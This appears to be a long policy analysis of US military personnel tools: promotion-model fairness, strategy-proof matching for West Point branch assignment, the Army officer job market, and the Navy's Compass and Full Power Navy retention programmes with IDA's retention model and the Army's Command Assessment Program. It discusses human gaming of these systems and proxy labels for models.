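Cabreros and colleagues identify three aims in Pentagon policy statements of the time: decisions should be blind to race and sex, they should reward merit, and the force should reflect the country. For a model, the second aim could mean choosing the same share of each group's deserving officers, and the third could mean choosing the same share of each group as a whole.

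These rules conflict when the groups' success rates differ. Suppose a model chooses 100 people from two groups of 100, and we somehow know who would do well:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would do well | 60 | 40 |
| Chosen | 60 | 40 |
| Chosen and would do well | 48 | 32 |
| Chosen but would do badly | 12 | 8 |

The model treats the two groups equally in some ways. It selects 80% of the good officers in each group, and 80% of those it selects from each group do well. But it selects 60% of group A and only 40% of group B. Unsuitable officers are also more likely to be promoted in group A (12 of 40) than in group B (8 of 60).

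Now suppose the force gives each group 50 places and still finds 80% of the good officers in each. Group A's list then has 48 good officers and two unsuitable ones, while group B's has 32 and 18. The force promotes the same share of each group, but over a third of those promoted from group B would do badly, compared with 4% from group A. More accurate predictions would not remove the conflict, because a perfect model would choose 60 officers from group A and 40 from group B.

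Real data make the choice harder, because nobody knows who would have done well. Developers usually put "was promoted" in the first row instead. If past boards demanded more from group B, they caused part of the difference between 60 and 40, and a test of whether deserving officers are treated equally would use the wrong list of deserving officers.

### Whether to correct for group differences

The best argument for correction is that past boards may have held groups to different standards. If boards demanded more from one group, its members who narrowly missed promotion may be better than people from other groups who narrowly made it. A lower cut-off for that group would then select better officers. The tool Cabreros and colleagues built can set separate cut-offs and show how much each reduces accuracy. Separate cut-offs are at least easier to check than an instruction to value diversity,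 which board members must interpret for themselves. Some of the lost accuracy may be harmless, since it partly measures disagreement with the old boards.

Opponents reply that separate cut-offs treat two officers with identical files differently because of race or sex. The adjustment is also crude, because a minority officer who had every good posting gets the same help as one who had none. And if the gap reflects missing experience, a lower cut-off may put people into jobs the force never prepared them for.

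Correcting scores for bias is easiest to defend when the source of the bias can be identified. If raters in one branch use different words for equally good work, for example, the Army can correct the scores of everyone whose report contains those words. A cut-off based on race is harder to defend because it assumes a cause for a gap that researchers have not yet explained.

The Pentagon opposes such adjustments. Orders issued in 2025 bar preferences based on race or sex. In September 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officers that the military had promoted too many leaders "based on their race, based on gender quotas". A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that a review of promotion standards was meant to make them "objective, data-driven, and focused on warfighter capability", but the official had no new metrics to announce.

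Hegseth has also blocked at least 40 senior promotions without giving reasons, about half of them for women and people of colour, according to the New York Times. Robinson (2026), in *Women's Share of Top Military Promotions Falls as Hegseth Blocks Nominees*, counted eight women among 201 nominees for senior posts in 2026 by early August. That 4% share was less than half the average of the past ten years, although such small numbers vary a lot and women's share reached a record in 2025. Final promotions reflect these vetoes, so the boards' original lists would be cleaner labels for training a model. Developers would also need to keep data on race and sex, separate from the model's inputs, to check its scores for bias, as the Army did with AutoCSL.

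## Gaming in the assignment of West Point cadets to Army branches

Each year the US Army assigns about a thousand graduating cadets at West Point, its military academy, to branches such as infantry, aviation and military intelligence. It uses a matching rule, a fixed set of steps that turns the cadets' preferences and the Army's priorities into assignments. Unlike AutoCSL or the Navy's learned job recommendations, the rule is not based on past data, so researchers can prove when cadets would gain by misreporting their preferences.

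### Paying for a branch with extra years

*Redesigning the US Army's Branching Process* (Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez, 2024) traces the rule back to a practice used until the late 1970s. Officials called out cadets' names in an auditorium in order of merit, and each cadet picked a branch that still had room. The order of merit list combines academic, military and physical scores. From the 1980s, cadets handed in ranked lists of branches instead, but they were still assigned in order of merit. Nobody could gain by lying about their preferences, because a cadet's list only determined which of the remaining branches he or she got.

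In 2006 the Army added a second aim, retention, because too many junior officers were leaving. West Point graduates owe five years of service. A cadet who volunteered to serve eight in a particular branch now got priority for a quarter of that branch's places. Critics objected that cadets low on the list could "buy" a branch ahead of better-ranked classmates.

The 2006 rule worked like this:

1. Each cadet ranks the branches and separately ticks those in which he or she would serve eight years.
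2. Each cadet applies to his or her first choice.
3. Each branch provisionally fills three-quarters of its places in order of merit. It fills the rest with volunteers, also in order of merit, and gives any places left over to non-volunteers. It rejects everyone else.
4. Rejected cadets apply to their next choice, and the branches choose again from their old and new applicants, until there are no more rejections.
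5. Volunteers in the last quarter of places owe eight years, and everyone else owes five.

A volunteer in the last quarter owed eight years even if nobody else had competed for the place. A cadet who liked aviation best might still have preferred five years in the infantry to eight in aviation, but the form gave cadets no way to say so.

Sönmez and Switzer (2013), in *Matching With (Branch-of-Choice) Contracts at the United States Military Academy*, proposed a replacement that was strategy-proof, meaning that no cadet could gain by misreporting preferences. Under their rule, a higher merit rank could also never leave a cadet worse off, which the 2006 rule did not guarantee.

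The Army kept the 2006 rule for several more years. The rule's failures were rare, and staff could correct the visible ones by cancelling the extra years of service. Other failures might have put cadets in the wrong branch, but the Army could not verify them because the form didn't collect the necessary preferences. The lack of verified cases was a poor reason to trust the rule, since failing to collect those preferences was one of its faults.

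### The 2020 replacement

For the class of 2020, the Army gave the branches more influence over assignments. The branches interviewed cadets and sorted them into high, medium and low tiers. Each branch then ranked cadets by tier, and by merit within a tier. A cadet who offered to serve extra years moved ahead of everyone in the same tier who had not.

The Army designed the new rule in a hurry and made two changes that turned out badly. The advantage for volunteers now applied to all of a branch's places instead of a quarter of them. The Army also decided who owed extra years only after assigning branches, starting with each branch's lowest-priority volunteer and working up until a quarter of its new officers owed eight years. If a branch took 100 cadets and 50 had volunteered, the 25 lowest-priority volunteers owed eight years, while the other 25 had received the same advantage without owing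 any extra years.

### Three cadets and two places

Suppose Adams, Baker and Clark, in that order of merit, have the same first-choice branch and are in the same tier. The branch has two places, and volunteers have priority for one of them. Greenberg and colleagues use this example to analyse the 2020 rule. The table shows the outcome under all three rules, including the redesigned one that West Point adopted for the class of 2021. The numbers are years of service, and a cadet who isn't listed goes to another branch.

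| Willing to serve eight years | 2006 rule | 2020 rule | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Baker | Adams 5, Baker 8 | Adams 5, Baker 8 | Adams 5, Baker 5 |
| Only Adams | Adams 5, Baker 5 | Adams 8, Baker 5 | Adams 5, Baker 5 |
| Baker and Clark | Adams 5, Baker 8 | Baker 5, Clark 8 | Adams 5, Baker 8 |

Under the 2020 rule, Adams can lose by being honest. If only Adams volunteers, Adams owes eight years of service while the lower-ranked Baker owes five. Adams would have got the same place for five years by not volunteering.

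If Baker and Clark volunteer and Adams doesn't, they move ahead of Adams and take the two places. Clark, the lower-ranked volunteer, owes the extra years. Baker owes only five, which Adams would gladly have served. Adams could prevent this by pretending to be willing to serve eight. With all three volunteering, Adams and Baker would get the places on merit. Baker, the lower-ranked of the two, would owe the extra years, and Adams would owe five.

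Adams's best answer therefore depends on what the others write. Greenberg and colleagues also consider cadets who don't know one another's wishes and are each equally likely to be willing or unwilling. Under the paper's assumed payoffs, honesty is then the best choice for every cadet on average, but Adams still does worse than Baker in one of these two ways in a quarter of cases.

### How often it happened

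Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez (2021), in *Mechanism Design meets Priority Design*, counted such failures in West Point's records. A cadet can appear in more than one row.

| Cadets who | 2006 rule, average per class, 2014–2019 | 2020 rule, class of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Owed extra years they could have avoided by not volunteering | 22 | 85 |
| Were part of a case in which a lower-ranked cadet visibly did better | 20 | 75 |
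| Got a place for five years only because they had volunteered | 0 | 18 |

The class of 2020 had 1,089 cadets, so about one in thirteen owed extra years unnecessarily. The 18 cases in the last row are harder to correct, because each of those cadets had taken a place that should have gone to someone else. The records can't show how many of them were bluffing, since some may have been willing to serve eight years. The counts also leave out any unfair results that could not be detected from the form.

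West Point's leaders anticipated the problem and tried to help. They ran the assignment rule on preliminary preferences, showed cadets the likely results, and gave them six days to change their answers. In the engineer branch, for example, most volunteers were in the high tier, but the trial run suggested that the branch would also take cadets from the medium tier. The high-tier volunteers therefore probably didn't need to offer extra years of service, and would likely owe them if they did. However, such a forecast is reliable only if most cadets keep their answers, and West Point was inviting all of them to reconsider.

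In a survey that 98% of the class answered, one cadet complained of having to "play games to avoid force branching", meaning assignment to an unwanted branch. Another wrote that the trial run "just created chaos" and panicked cadets into offering extra years of service.

MOAA's *West Point Holds First Branch Night Under Army's New Talent-Management System* reported official results in which 96% of cadets got one of their top three choices. That figure is based on the lists cadets submitted, so it includes any cadet who moved a safe branch to the top out of caution and then got it.

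### The redesigned rule

Cadets in the class of 2021 ranked combinations of branch and length of service in a single list. For example, a cadet could rank aviation for five years first, infantry for five years second, and aviation for eight years third. One cadet had suggested almost exactly this format in the survey. The Army had long worried that such lists would be too complicated, but 50% of respondents preferred them and only 21% preferred the old form.

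Each cadet applies for the top entry on their list. The branch fills its ordinary places by priority, then fills its remaining places by also considering offers of extra years of service, and rejects the other applicants. A rejected cadet applies for the next entry on their list, which may be the same branch with a longer service term. Cadets therefore offer a branch eight years of service only after it has rejected them for a five-year term.

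In the table's last row, all three cadets first apply for five years, and the branch rejects Clark. Clark then offers eight years and displaces Baker. Baker makes the same offer and regains the place because of higher merit. Adams holds the ordinary place throughout.

Greenberg and colleagues proved that this is the only rule in which cadets rank such combinations that meets all five of the Army's requirements:

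- No cadet gets an assignment that he or she would refuse. Cadets can leave the Army, although those who do must usually repay the cost of their education, which was $236,052 for the class of 2018.
- No place stays empty while an unassigned cadet wants it for the normal term.
- No cadet prefers the branch and terms given to someone with lower priority for that branch.
- Extra years raise a cadet's priority exactly as much as the Army's policy states.
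- No cadet can gain by misreporting preferences.

The Army later adopted the same rule for more than 3,000 cadets from the Reserve Officer Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities.

### What the Army had to spell out

The proof takes the Army's priorities as given, so the Army had to state them precisely. It had to decide how many places in each branch should favour cadets who offered to serve extra years, and how far that offer should outweigh the branch's opinion of a cadet. Branches wanted cadets who suited them, while longer service would help the Army keep officers.

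Because cadets' lists were honest, Greenberg and colleagues could measure this trade-off by rerunning the new rule on the class of 2021's preferences under different policies. If a quarter of places had favoured cadets who volunteered for extra service, and volunteering had moved them ahead only of others in their tier, 44 cadets would have owed extra years. The Army instead chose to favour volunteers for 35% of places and to let those in the high and medium tiers move ahead of everyone. Under that policy the number was 68, which added 24 cadets and 72 years of service. The Army could have raised the number to 89 by giving low-tier volunteers the same advantage, but the branches objected.

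Leaving such choices to the Army also helped the reform succeed. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reports that Army officers dismissed an early proposal by Switzer that would have changed an Army policy unrelated to the 2006 rule's faults.

### A fair procedure with a questionable ranking

The five guarantees would still hold if the Army ranked cadets alphabetically. Adams would never lose a branch to Baker on terms Adams wanted, and no cadet could gain by lying about their preferences, but the assignments would have nothing to do with ability.

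The order of merit list is a better way to rank cadets than alphabetical order, but it is still a proxy objective. Academic, military and physical scores at West Point stand in for how well someone will lead a platoon or analyse intelligence. If the list gives too much weight to grades, that mistake will affect every assignment made under the new rule. The rule also can't stop cadets from choosing easier courses to improve their rank or rehearsing for branch interviews, because strategy-proofness covers only the preferences they submit.

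Branches finalize cadets' tiers before cadets submit their lists of preferred branches, so a cadet can't get a better tier by promising to rank a branch first. The Army's market for serving officers doesn't have this safeguard.

### Deals in the officer market

The Army Talent Alignment Process matches more than 14,000 officers a year to new jobs. Officers rank jobs and units rank officers on a website that stays open for six to eight weeks. During that time, officers and units can interview each other and change their rankings.

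*An Experimental Evaluation of Deferred Acceptance* (Davis, Greenberg and Jones, 2023) describes a randomised trial in this market in late 2019. The trial covered 9,577 officers in 115 markets, each for one rank and occupation, such as infantry captains. In some markets, career managers matched officers to jobs by hand. In the others, they used deferred acceptance, an algorithm in which officers apply to jobs in order of preference and each job is held for the highest-ranked applicant so far. The managers could still adjust the algorithm's matches.

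The algorithm reduced the share of officers who had lost a job to someone the unit liked less from 9.6% to 6.4%. It also saved the managers work. Officers were 1.1 percentage points more likely to be in the Army a year later, but this gain had almost disappeared by the second year. On average, the trial found no effect on top ratings or promotions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the Army limits the number of both, however well its officers do. Promotion rates did rise by 2.9 percentage points among officers whose career managers were new to the job.

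Davis and colleagues suspect that private deals limited the algorithm's benefits. If an officer and a unit agree to rank each other first, the algorithm will always match them, and managers working by hand usually did the same. In both groups, about 45% of matches were between an officer and a unit that had ranked each other first. Some of these pairs may have liked each other best without making a deal, so the researchers looked at units that advertised several identical jobs and ranked officers separately for each. An officer with no inside information would have to guess which listing to put first. Among officers who were ranked first for one of these jobs and who ranked one of the jobs first themselves, more than 90% picked the listing for which the unit had ranked them first, over twice the rate expected from guessing.

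Deals like this can benefit officers even though deferred acceptance is strategy-proof in theory, because the theory assumes that units' rankings don't depend on what officers tell them. Davis and colleagues show this with three officers who all prefer job A to B and B to C. Suppose each officer values the jobs at 10, 8 and 0. If everyone is honest and the units rank officers at random, each officer gets 6 on average. But if the unit offering job B favours anyone who ranks it first, an officer who does so while the others stay honest is certain to get job B, worth 8.

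The Army then adopted the algorithm for all these markets, and the deals continued. In a survey after the 2020 market, 66% of responding officers said they had changed their preferences to try to secure a mutual first choice. Before the 2021 market, the Army made everyone acknowledge a user agreement that prohibited officers and units from asking about each other's rankings. That year 58% still said they had changed their preferences, and 38% said the job they ranked first was not their true favourite.

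Some of this contact is useful, since a unit can learn things from a conversation that an officer's file leaves out. But it favours officers who already know people in the right units. It also makes the rankings less reliable as data, because a model trained on officers' first choices to predict what they want would often learn which deals they thought they could get.

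## The US Navy's job recommendations and retention tools

Enlisted sailors in the US Navy apply for their next job through a website called MyNavy Assignment. They normally get three application cycles, known as "looks", and a personnel official called a detailer makes the final decision. More than 200,000 enlisted sailors move about every three years, so detailers have little time for each one. The Navy has therefore added two tools: Project Compass, which recommends jobs, and Full Power Navy, which is meant to persuade sailors to stay.

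Officials have promoted both tools by citing re-enlistment figures. Re-enlistment is easy to count, but a navy can keep more sailors without assigning any of them to jobs they would do better.

### How Project Compass recommends jobs

Compass starts with the jobs the fleet most wants to fill. Compass gives each job a match score based on the sailor's qualifications and stated preferences, according to the U.S. Navy's page on the tool. Before a cycle opens, it emails each sailor up to 14 recommendations if it finds strong matches, and as few as three if it doesn't. Sailors can ignore the list and apply for other jobs.

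The Navy has not published the weights behind the score, but they can easily determine which job ranks first. Suppose a technician rates 0.9 on qualifications for a job in Norfolk and 0.6 for one in San Diego, but prefers San Diego, with preference ratings of 0.4 for Norfolk and 1.0 for San Diego. If qualifications count for 70% of the score and preference for the rest, Norfolk ranks first, 0.75 to 0.72. If qualifications count for 60%, San Diego ranks first, 0.76 to 0.70. Past data can't settle which weighting is right, because that depends on how much job fit the Navy is willing to give up to make a sailor happier.

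Compass leaves out several family matters, including a relative's special medical needs, a spouse who also serves, and a child who needs to finish high school. Detailers handle these separately. This keeps sensitive information out of the score, but the top recommendation may be a job the sailor can't take. Rear Admiral Jeffrey Heames of Navy Personnel Command told Military Times that location was the most common reason for leaving, and location often matters because of family.

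The tool also relies on sailors to keep their preferences up to date and state them honestly. Researchers showed that honesty is always a cadet's best choice under West Point's redesigned rule, but the Navy has not shown the same for its tool.

### More applications, but better matches?

Heames also reported that sailors who got recommendations by email made three applications, while those who didn't made two. The Navy hopes the extra applications will lead to better matches.

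The emails may have prompted the extra applications, but recipients and non-recipients may also have differed from the start, because the Navy did not choose recipients at random. Compass excludes special warfare sailors, musicians and nuclear specialists, among others, whose job markets may work differently. Sailors whose contracts end well before their next move get fewer chances to apply. Sailors seeking promotion through a new job can apply for up to ten jobs at the next grade in each cycle, according to DVIDS's *Billet Based Advancement Gives Sailors More Control of Their Careers*, so a group with more of these sailors would probably make more applications with or without Compass.

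Even a real increase in applications may not improve the matches. Suppose 300 sailors are competing for 300 jobs, and each submits three applications instead of two. If all 300 extra applications go to the 50 most popular shore jobs, those jobs get an average of six more applicants each, while hard-to-fill ships get no more. The Navy still fills 300 jobs, and more sailors are disappointed. Compass would help more if it directed some of those applications to jobs with no qualified applicants, so the number of such jobs would be a better measure than applications per sailor.

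Sailors can also be wrong about which jobs suit them. The American Association for Physician Leadership describes research on companies that let employees choose their own tasks. The researchers projected that this would lower productivity, because employees often lacked clear information about their own strengths and the company's priorities. Compass might correct this by showing sailors jobs they are qualified for but hadn't considered. It might also make the problem worse by giving more weight to what they already wanted. The Navy can't tell which effect is occurring from the number of applications.

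### How Full Power Navy finds sailors who may leave

Full Power Navy began in early 2025. Military Times describes it as an AI-powered decision support tool, but the published instructions describe a simpler way of choosing sailors. According to the July version of the U.S. Navy's *Case Routing Guidance* (2025), personnel staff opened cases for sailors nearing the end of their contracts. They also considered each sailor's next move date, years of service, specialty and a few administrative codes. These criteria identify sailors who must soon decide whether to stay, without predicting who is likely to leave.

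Commanders then talked to the sailors and reported one of several answers. A sailor who meant to stay normally needed no further help. A commander could advise against keeping someone who was, for example, facing legal action. If a sailor was "on the fence", the commander could request a retention agent, who would try to find the sailor a more attractive job. Commanders also recorded the main reasons for each decision.

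Heames compared the offers to "a curated opportunity" based on the jobs available that day. Agents mainly offer leftover jobs. They can open negotiations for sailors who have used up the normal three looks, but they can't award a promotion.

By April 2026 the Navy had opened 124,650 Full Power Navy cases for 120,484 sailors. Of about 70,000 closed cases, more than 22,000 were duplicates, according to the Navy Pay and Personnel Support Center's *Procedure Update* (2026). Only about 4,000 Full Power Navy cases were extra cases for the same sailors, so most of the duplicates were probably separate re-enlistment or separation requests. The July 2025 guidance had warned that an undecided sailor could end up with both an open retention case and a separation request. Anyone who trained a model on these files would first have to work out which of the two recorded what the sailor did.

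Since August 2026, the sailor or the command has had to request a case. The change should let agents spend more time with sailors who want help. It also makes the programme harder to evaluate, because the Navy no longer opens a case for nearly everyone approaching a decision, and sailors who ask for help may be more willing to stay than those who don't.

### Three retention claims

Officials have made three claims about how many more sailors are staying in the Navy. Heames made the first two a little over a year after Full Power Navy began. Ben Kohlmann, the Navy's assistant secretary for manpower, made the third, which DefenseScoop reported in *Navy looking to expand AI-enabled pilot for talent management*. Kohlmann did not name the tool, but his description of software that emails sailors a list of ten suitable jobs matches Compass.

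| Claim | Programme | Sailors it covers | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 sailors "converted" | Full Power Navy | Those who had begun the process of leaving | None; this is a count |
| 20% more staying | Full Power Navy | Those with 5 to 20 years' service in high-need specialties | Not stated |
| 40% more staying for a second term | Job recommendations, apparently Compass | First-term sailors; about "a couple thousand" people had joined the pilot | "Previously outside of this" |

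The last two rows aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that job recommendations work twice as well as Full Power Navy. One claim is about sailors with at least five years' service, and the other is mostly about people finishing their first contract. Kohlmann's baseline could be earlier sailors, sailors outside the pilot, or both. He also spoke of an increase in the number who stayed, which could rise simply because more sailors reached the end of a contract. The size of the effects is also unclear. If half of a group used to stay, "20% more" could mean that 60% now stay, or 70% if Heames meant percentage points.

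By April 2026, more than 3,600 sailors who had meant to leave had decided to stay, according to the Navy's Full Power Navy page. That is about 3% of the 120,484 sailors with cases. Some of the 3,600 would have changed their minds without an agent's help. If a tenth of all sailors with cases first meant to leave, and a fifth of those would have decided to stay anyway, that would account for about 2,400 people, or two-thirds of the total. The true share could be much smaller, but the Navy can't estimate it without knowing what happened to similar sailors who didn't get an offer.

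Sailors had other new reasons to stay. The Navy was offering re-enlistment bonuses of up to $120,000 and had relaxed its limits on how long sailors of each grade can serve, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. *Navy may shorten some at-sea tours to aid retention* (Seck, 2026) reports that retention was also strong across the whole Navy, which met more than 99% of its re-enlistment goals in 2025. An increase that would have happened anyway should not be credited to either tool.

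Lockwood, Gelder and colleagues explain in *Leveraging Machine Learning in Defense Personnel Analyses* (2020) that a forecast can reveal a likely shortage of people but can't show whether a policy would prevent it. To find out, researchers need an experiment, or a policy that reached some people and not others for essentially random reasons. The Navy could have chosen by lottery which specialties received Compass emails, as the Army did with its matching algorithm. Choosing individual sailors by lottery would be less reliable, because sailors with and without emails would compete for the same jobs.

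Lockwood and colleagues also recommend recording every option a person received, as well as the one they chose. This matters especially for Full Power Navy. If two sailors turn down an agent and leave, one may have refused a job near home while the other got no useful offer. Without a record of the offers, the two cases look the same in the data.

### What a decision to stay measures

A sailor may re-enlist out of commitment to the Navy, or because of a bonus, a spouse's job or a weak civilian job market. Someone with 18 years' service may stay mainly because a pension begins at 20 years. A model that uses "re-enlisted" as its label learns from all of these cases together, whatever the reason.

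Whether a sailor stays or leaves, which is the label a retention model learns from, can also depend on circumstances rather than on the sailor. *Record-long deployments add new layer to sailors’ reenlistment decisions* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes a sailor on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln who had planned to re-enlist but was reconsidering after more than nine months at sea. If this sailor leaves and an equally able friend on a ship with a shorter deployment stays, a model may treat any other difference between them as a sign of commitment.

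The reasons sailors give for leaving depend on who asks. Seck reports that sailors most often blamed the pace of operations in the Navy's exit surveys, while Heames named location. Each may be true of a different group. Sailors may also raise location with retention agents because an agent can change it, but can't change the pace of operations.

Retention is a particularly poor proxy for ability where civilian employers want the same skills. Suppose a specialty has 40 outstanding technicians and 60 average ones, and companies hire away 20 of the outstanding technicians and 15 of the average ones. The Navy keeps 50% of the outstanding group and 75% of the average group, so a model that ranks technicians by their chance of staying would tend to put the average ones first. That ranking could help the Navy decide where to offer bonuses, but it would be a bad way to choose who gets the most demanding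 jobs.

### IDA's retention model

IDA, the institute that also studied Navy promotions, produced the most detailed public account of a military retention model. It built the first version of the model for the Pentagon in 2018 and later adapted it for the Army. *Retention Prediction Model* (Gelder, Marcusse and colleagues, 2023) describes the Army version, which estimates how likely each person is to remain after one quarter, two quarters and so on.

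For each quarter, the model estimates the chance that someone who has stayed so far will stay again. It then multiplies these chances:

H(t, x) = f₁(x) × f₂(x) × … × fₜ(x)

Here x is the information about the person, f₁ is the chance of staying through the first quarter, and H is the chance of still being in the Army after t quarters. An officer with a 98% chance of staying through each quarter has about a 78% chance of staying for three years, or 12 quarters, since 0.98¹² ≈ 0.78.

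The model estimates each chance with gradient-boosted trees. Like AutoCSL's random forest, this method combines many decision trees, but it builds them one after another so that each new tree corrects errors in the earlier ones. The inputs include pay, deployments, family details, the civilian job market, fitness scores and evaluation reports. The family details might include, for instance, that an officer has two children under six or got divorced in the past year.

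Gelder and colleagues tested forecasts made for 78,425 officers in September 2019:

| | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who stayed | 92% | 75% |
| Forecasts that were right | 96.3% | 82.2% |
| Those forecast to leave who did leave | 89.8% | 77.9% |
| Those who left whom the model had forecast to leave | 58.9% | 38.8% |

Predicting that every officer would stay would have been right 92% of the time after one year and 75% after three. The model did better, and when it predicted that someone would leave, it was usually right. But over three years it missed 11,833 of the 19,328 officers who left. A lower threshold for predicting a departure would catch more of them but also produce more false alarms.

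Some of the short-term accuracy comes from administrative records. The projected end of an officer's service and codes that IDA calls "direct indicators of exit" are among the most useful inputs for the first year. They help planners count future vacancies, but they may not show that an officer is leaving until the officer has already decided to. Adding the Army's own data, including ratings and fitness, raised the accuracy of three-year forecasts of who would stay only from 81.6% to 82.2%.

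The meaning of "left" also varies. IDA's list of exits includes retirement, disability, misconduct, involuntary release and departure at the end of required service. A force that wants to know who might accept a better job offer should separate these outcomes, because an officer whom the Army forced out did not choose to leave.

Deployments were an important predictor of retention from 2008 to 2016 but a much weaker one afterwards. A model trained on data from the later years could underestimate departures if long deployments become common again.

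Gelder and colleagues recommend using the forecasts to spot future shortages in groups, such as a rank or occupation, but warn that using them to manage individual careers is risky. If the Army gave the best development jobs to officers with a high predicted chance of staying, an officer with young children and a low score might get a dull job and leave because of it. The prediction would then be correct partly because the Army had acted on it.

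### Does it pay to say you might leave?

Gelder and colleagues warn that even a perfectly accurate forecast could create unintended incentives if the Army used it for individual careers. Full Power Navy creates a clear one, because a sailor who promises to stay normally gets no retention agent, while one who is undecided may get another chance to negotiate. A sailor who intends to stay could therefore gain by pretending to have doubts.

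Whether bluffing benefits a sailor depends on what the sailor gives up. Suppose a sailor values the job available through normal applications at 6. Holding out for an agent might bring a job worth 9, or one worth 4 if the good jobs are taken. Bluffing is better on average if the chance of the better job is above 40%, because 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6. Sailors who say they will stay can also get their next orders sooner, which gives some of them a reason to be honest.

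The U.S. Navy's rules in March 2025 did little to prevent bluffing. That month's version of its *Case Routing Guidance* (2025) set no quota and let commanders nominate most of their sailors if they considered them strong candidates. In July, the Navy Pay and Personnel Support Center's *Procedure Update* (2025) focused the programme on people who were "genuinely undecided" and told agents to consider a sailor's history of applications. Since August 2026, sailors have had to actively apply for jobs before they can get an agent. The Navy also states that sailors should not use the programme to hand-pick an assignment.

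These safeguards make bluffing less attractive, but a sailor could still satisfy the application rule by applying only for popular jobs they are unlikely to get. Commanders who know their sailors may recognise a bluff, but they may also have good reason to support it if it keeps a capable sailor from getting a miserable posting.

Nobody appears to have published evidence that sailors are bluffing about leaving. The Navy's warnings show that it foresaw some misuse, not that misuse occurred, and the Navy may have tightened the rules partly to reduce the workload. A successful bluff would be hard to detect, because if a sailor threatened to leave, got a better job and stayed, the Navy would record that as a success. The 3,600 retained sailors could include some who never planned to leave.

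An anonymous survey several months before the application cycle could help detect bluffing. If many more sailors told their commanders they were undecided than had said so anonymously, and the difference was largest in specialties with attractive spare jobs, bluffing would be a likely explanation. A few sailors changing their minds would not be evidence of bluffing, since people often change their minds as a decision gets closer.

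### Asking again after the move

RAND's advice to the Air Force would give a recommendation tool a better target than applications or retention. Calkins and colleagues recommend asking officers how satisfied they are with their jobs, in addition to collecting the ratings from position owners mentioned earlier. They also suggest separate recommendations for development, performance and satisfaction instead of one overall score. An officer could then choose between the job that offers the best training and another that suits the officer's present skills.

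The Navy could do the same by asking sailors and their supervisors about each match six months or a year after the move. A supervisor might report that a sailor does excellent work while the sailor reports being miserable. Together, these answers would show the Navy that the job suits the sailor's skills but the place or working conditions are wrong. A retention label would record only whether the sailor eventually left, perhaps years later and for another reason.

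Like the position owners' ratings, these answers would cover only the jobs sailors got, and sailors would answer more honestly if the Navy kept their answers out of promotion and re-enlistment decisions.

Calkins and colleagues also doubt that most officers have enough options in a single cycle to need personalised recommendations. Sailors in small Navy specialties may not have enough either. If a sailor has only five suitable jobs to choose from, a plain list with accurate descriptions might work nearly as well as Compass, and it would not need a score.

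## Testing officers directly instead of relying on their files

From 2020 to 2025, the US Army tested many candidates for command instead of judging them on their files alone. About 2,000 officers a year went through these tests, known as the Command Assessment Program (CAP), according to Fox News. In 2023, AutoCSL, the Army's screening algorithm, chose invitees for CAP.

Each part of CAP could add information the file lacked, but most parts also gave candidates a new way to prepare for the test instead of the job.

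| Part | What it could add to the file | How a candidate might raise the result without commanding better |
|---|---|---|
| Physical test | Present fitness | Getting fit only for the test |
| Written and cognitive tests | Reasoning and writing without a rater's help | Practising the question types |
| Ratings by peers and subordinates | Treatment of people who don't write the officer's reports | Going easy on subordinates beforehand |
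| Psychological questionnaires and interview | Traits such as conscientiousness and self-awareness | Giving the answers a good leader would give |
| Panel that can't see the candidate | Judgement of answers without the influence of appearance | Rehearsing |

The ratings by peers and subordinates were probably the most valuable addition. Superiors write evaluation reports, so an officer who bullies subordinates but delivers results can have an excellent file. Hiding the candidate from the panel was a more limited safeguard, because a candidate's voice or a story about an earlier job can still reveal a good deal about them.

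### How to tell whether the tests chose better commanders

A test like CAP is worth running only if it sometimes changes which officers are chosen, but the number of changes doesn't show whether the choices improved. Suppose the Army has 400 commands to fill, and the tests replace 100 of the officers whom a ranking by file would have chosen. That number could be the same whether the tests found better commanders or reshuffled the list at random.

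The Army could learn more by following the 400 officers who take command. Of these, 300 would have been chosen without the tests and 100 were chosen because of them. If the files were right, the 100 should do noticeably worse than the 300. If the 100 do just as well, the files underrated them. The Army can't make the same comparison for the 100 officers who lost their places, because they have no battalion to command. This is the problem of selective labels again.

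The comparison also needs a measure of how well officers command that doesn't come from another evaluation report. Removals for misconduct or poor leadership could serve, but they are rare. If the Army removes 2% of commanders, it will remove about two in a group of 100, and the difference between two and four could easily be chance. A survey of each battalion's soldiers would provide far more data, but it would unfairly favour CAP if it asked the same questions that CAP had asked the officer's earlier subordinates.

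### Why the Army dropped the program

Army Secretary Christine Wormuth made the Command Assessment Program (CAP) an official program of record in January 2025. Her successor, Dan Driscoll, paused it later that year, and the Army then cancelled it and went back to choosing commanders based on their past assignments, performance and potential. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote "Good riddance" and promised that promotions would depend only on "merit & performance". But the Army used CAP to choose commanders, not to decide promotions, and it is hard to call tests of fitness and reasoning a departure from merit. There are better grounds for doubting the psychological results, because a candidate can hardly dispute them.

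Another complaint was that officers were opting out. Fox News reports that about 54% of eligible senior officers declined to compete for command in the year before the cancellation, up from 40% in 2019. The Army didn't introduce CAP broadly until 2020, so many officers were already opting out before then. CAP may have caused some of the later rise, but family life and civilian jobs could also explain it.

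Whatever the cause, refusals on this scale limit how much any test can improve selection. If 1,000 officers are eligible for 400 commands and 40% decline, the Army can turn away one in three of those who compete. If 54% decline, only 460 compete and the Army can turn away 13% of them. Persuading good officers to compete might then improve command more than a better test would.

The Pentagon's new test, announced in September 2026, is for colonels and Navy captains, so it doesn't replace CAP for the lieutenant colonels who compete for battalion command.

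### A four-star general and a failed candidate

In December 2024 the Army fired General Charles Hamilton, the head of Army Materiel Command, which supplies and maintains the Army's equipment. An inspector general had investigated him for improperly influencing the selection process in favour of a lieutenant colonel who had failed her CAP assessment. Fox News reports that the investigation led to his firing and says the affair damaged CAP's credibility.

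The screen kept the panel from seeing the candidate, but a general who knew who was being assessed could still put this kind of pressure on the people running the process. Almost everyone in the Army is junior to a four-star general, and assessors may depend on such generals for their next job.

CAP at least produced a result that somebody had to get around. In a file-based system, a powerful sponsor can help a favourite years earlier with a top-block rating or a good posting, and no failed test contradicts the sponsor. The case is therefore a poor argument for going back to files, but it does show that a direct test needs protection from senior officers. Assessors could record their scores before any discussion, and the Army could log every outside contact and every request for a second attempt. An auditor could then check whether candidates with senior sponsors got more second attempts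 than others.

If an altered result stays in the records as a pass, it also becomes a false label for any model trained on or checked against those records.

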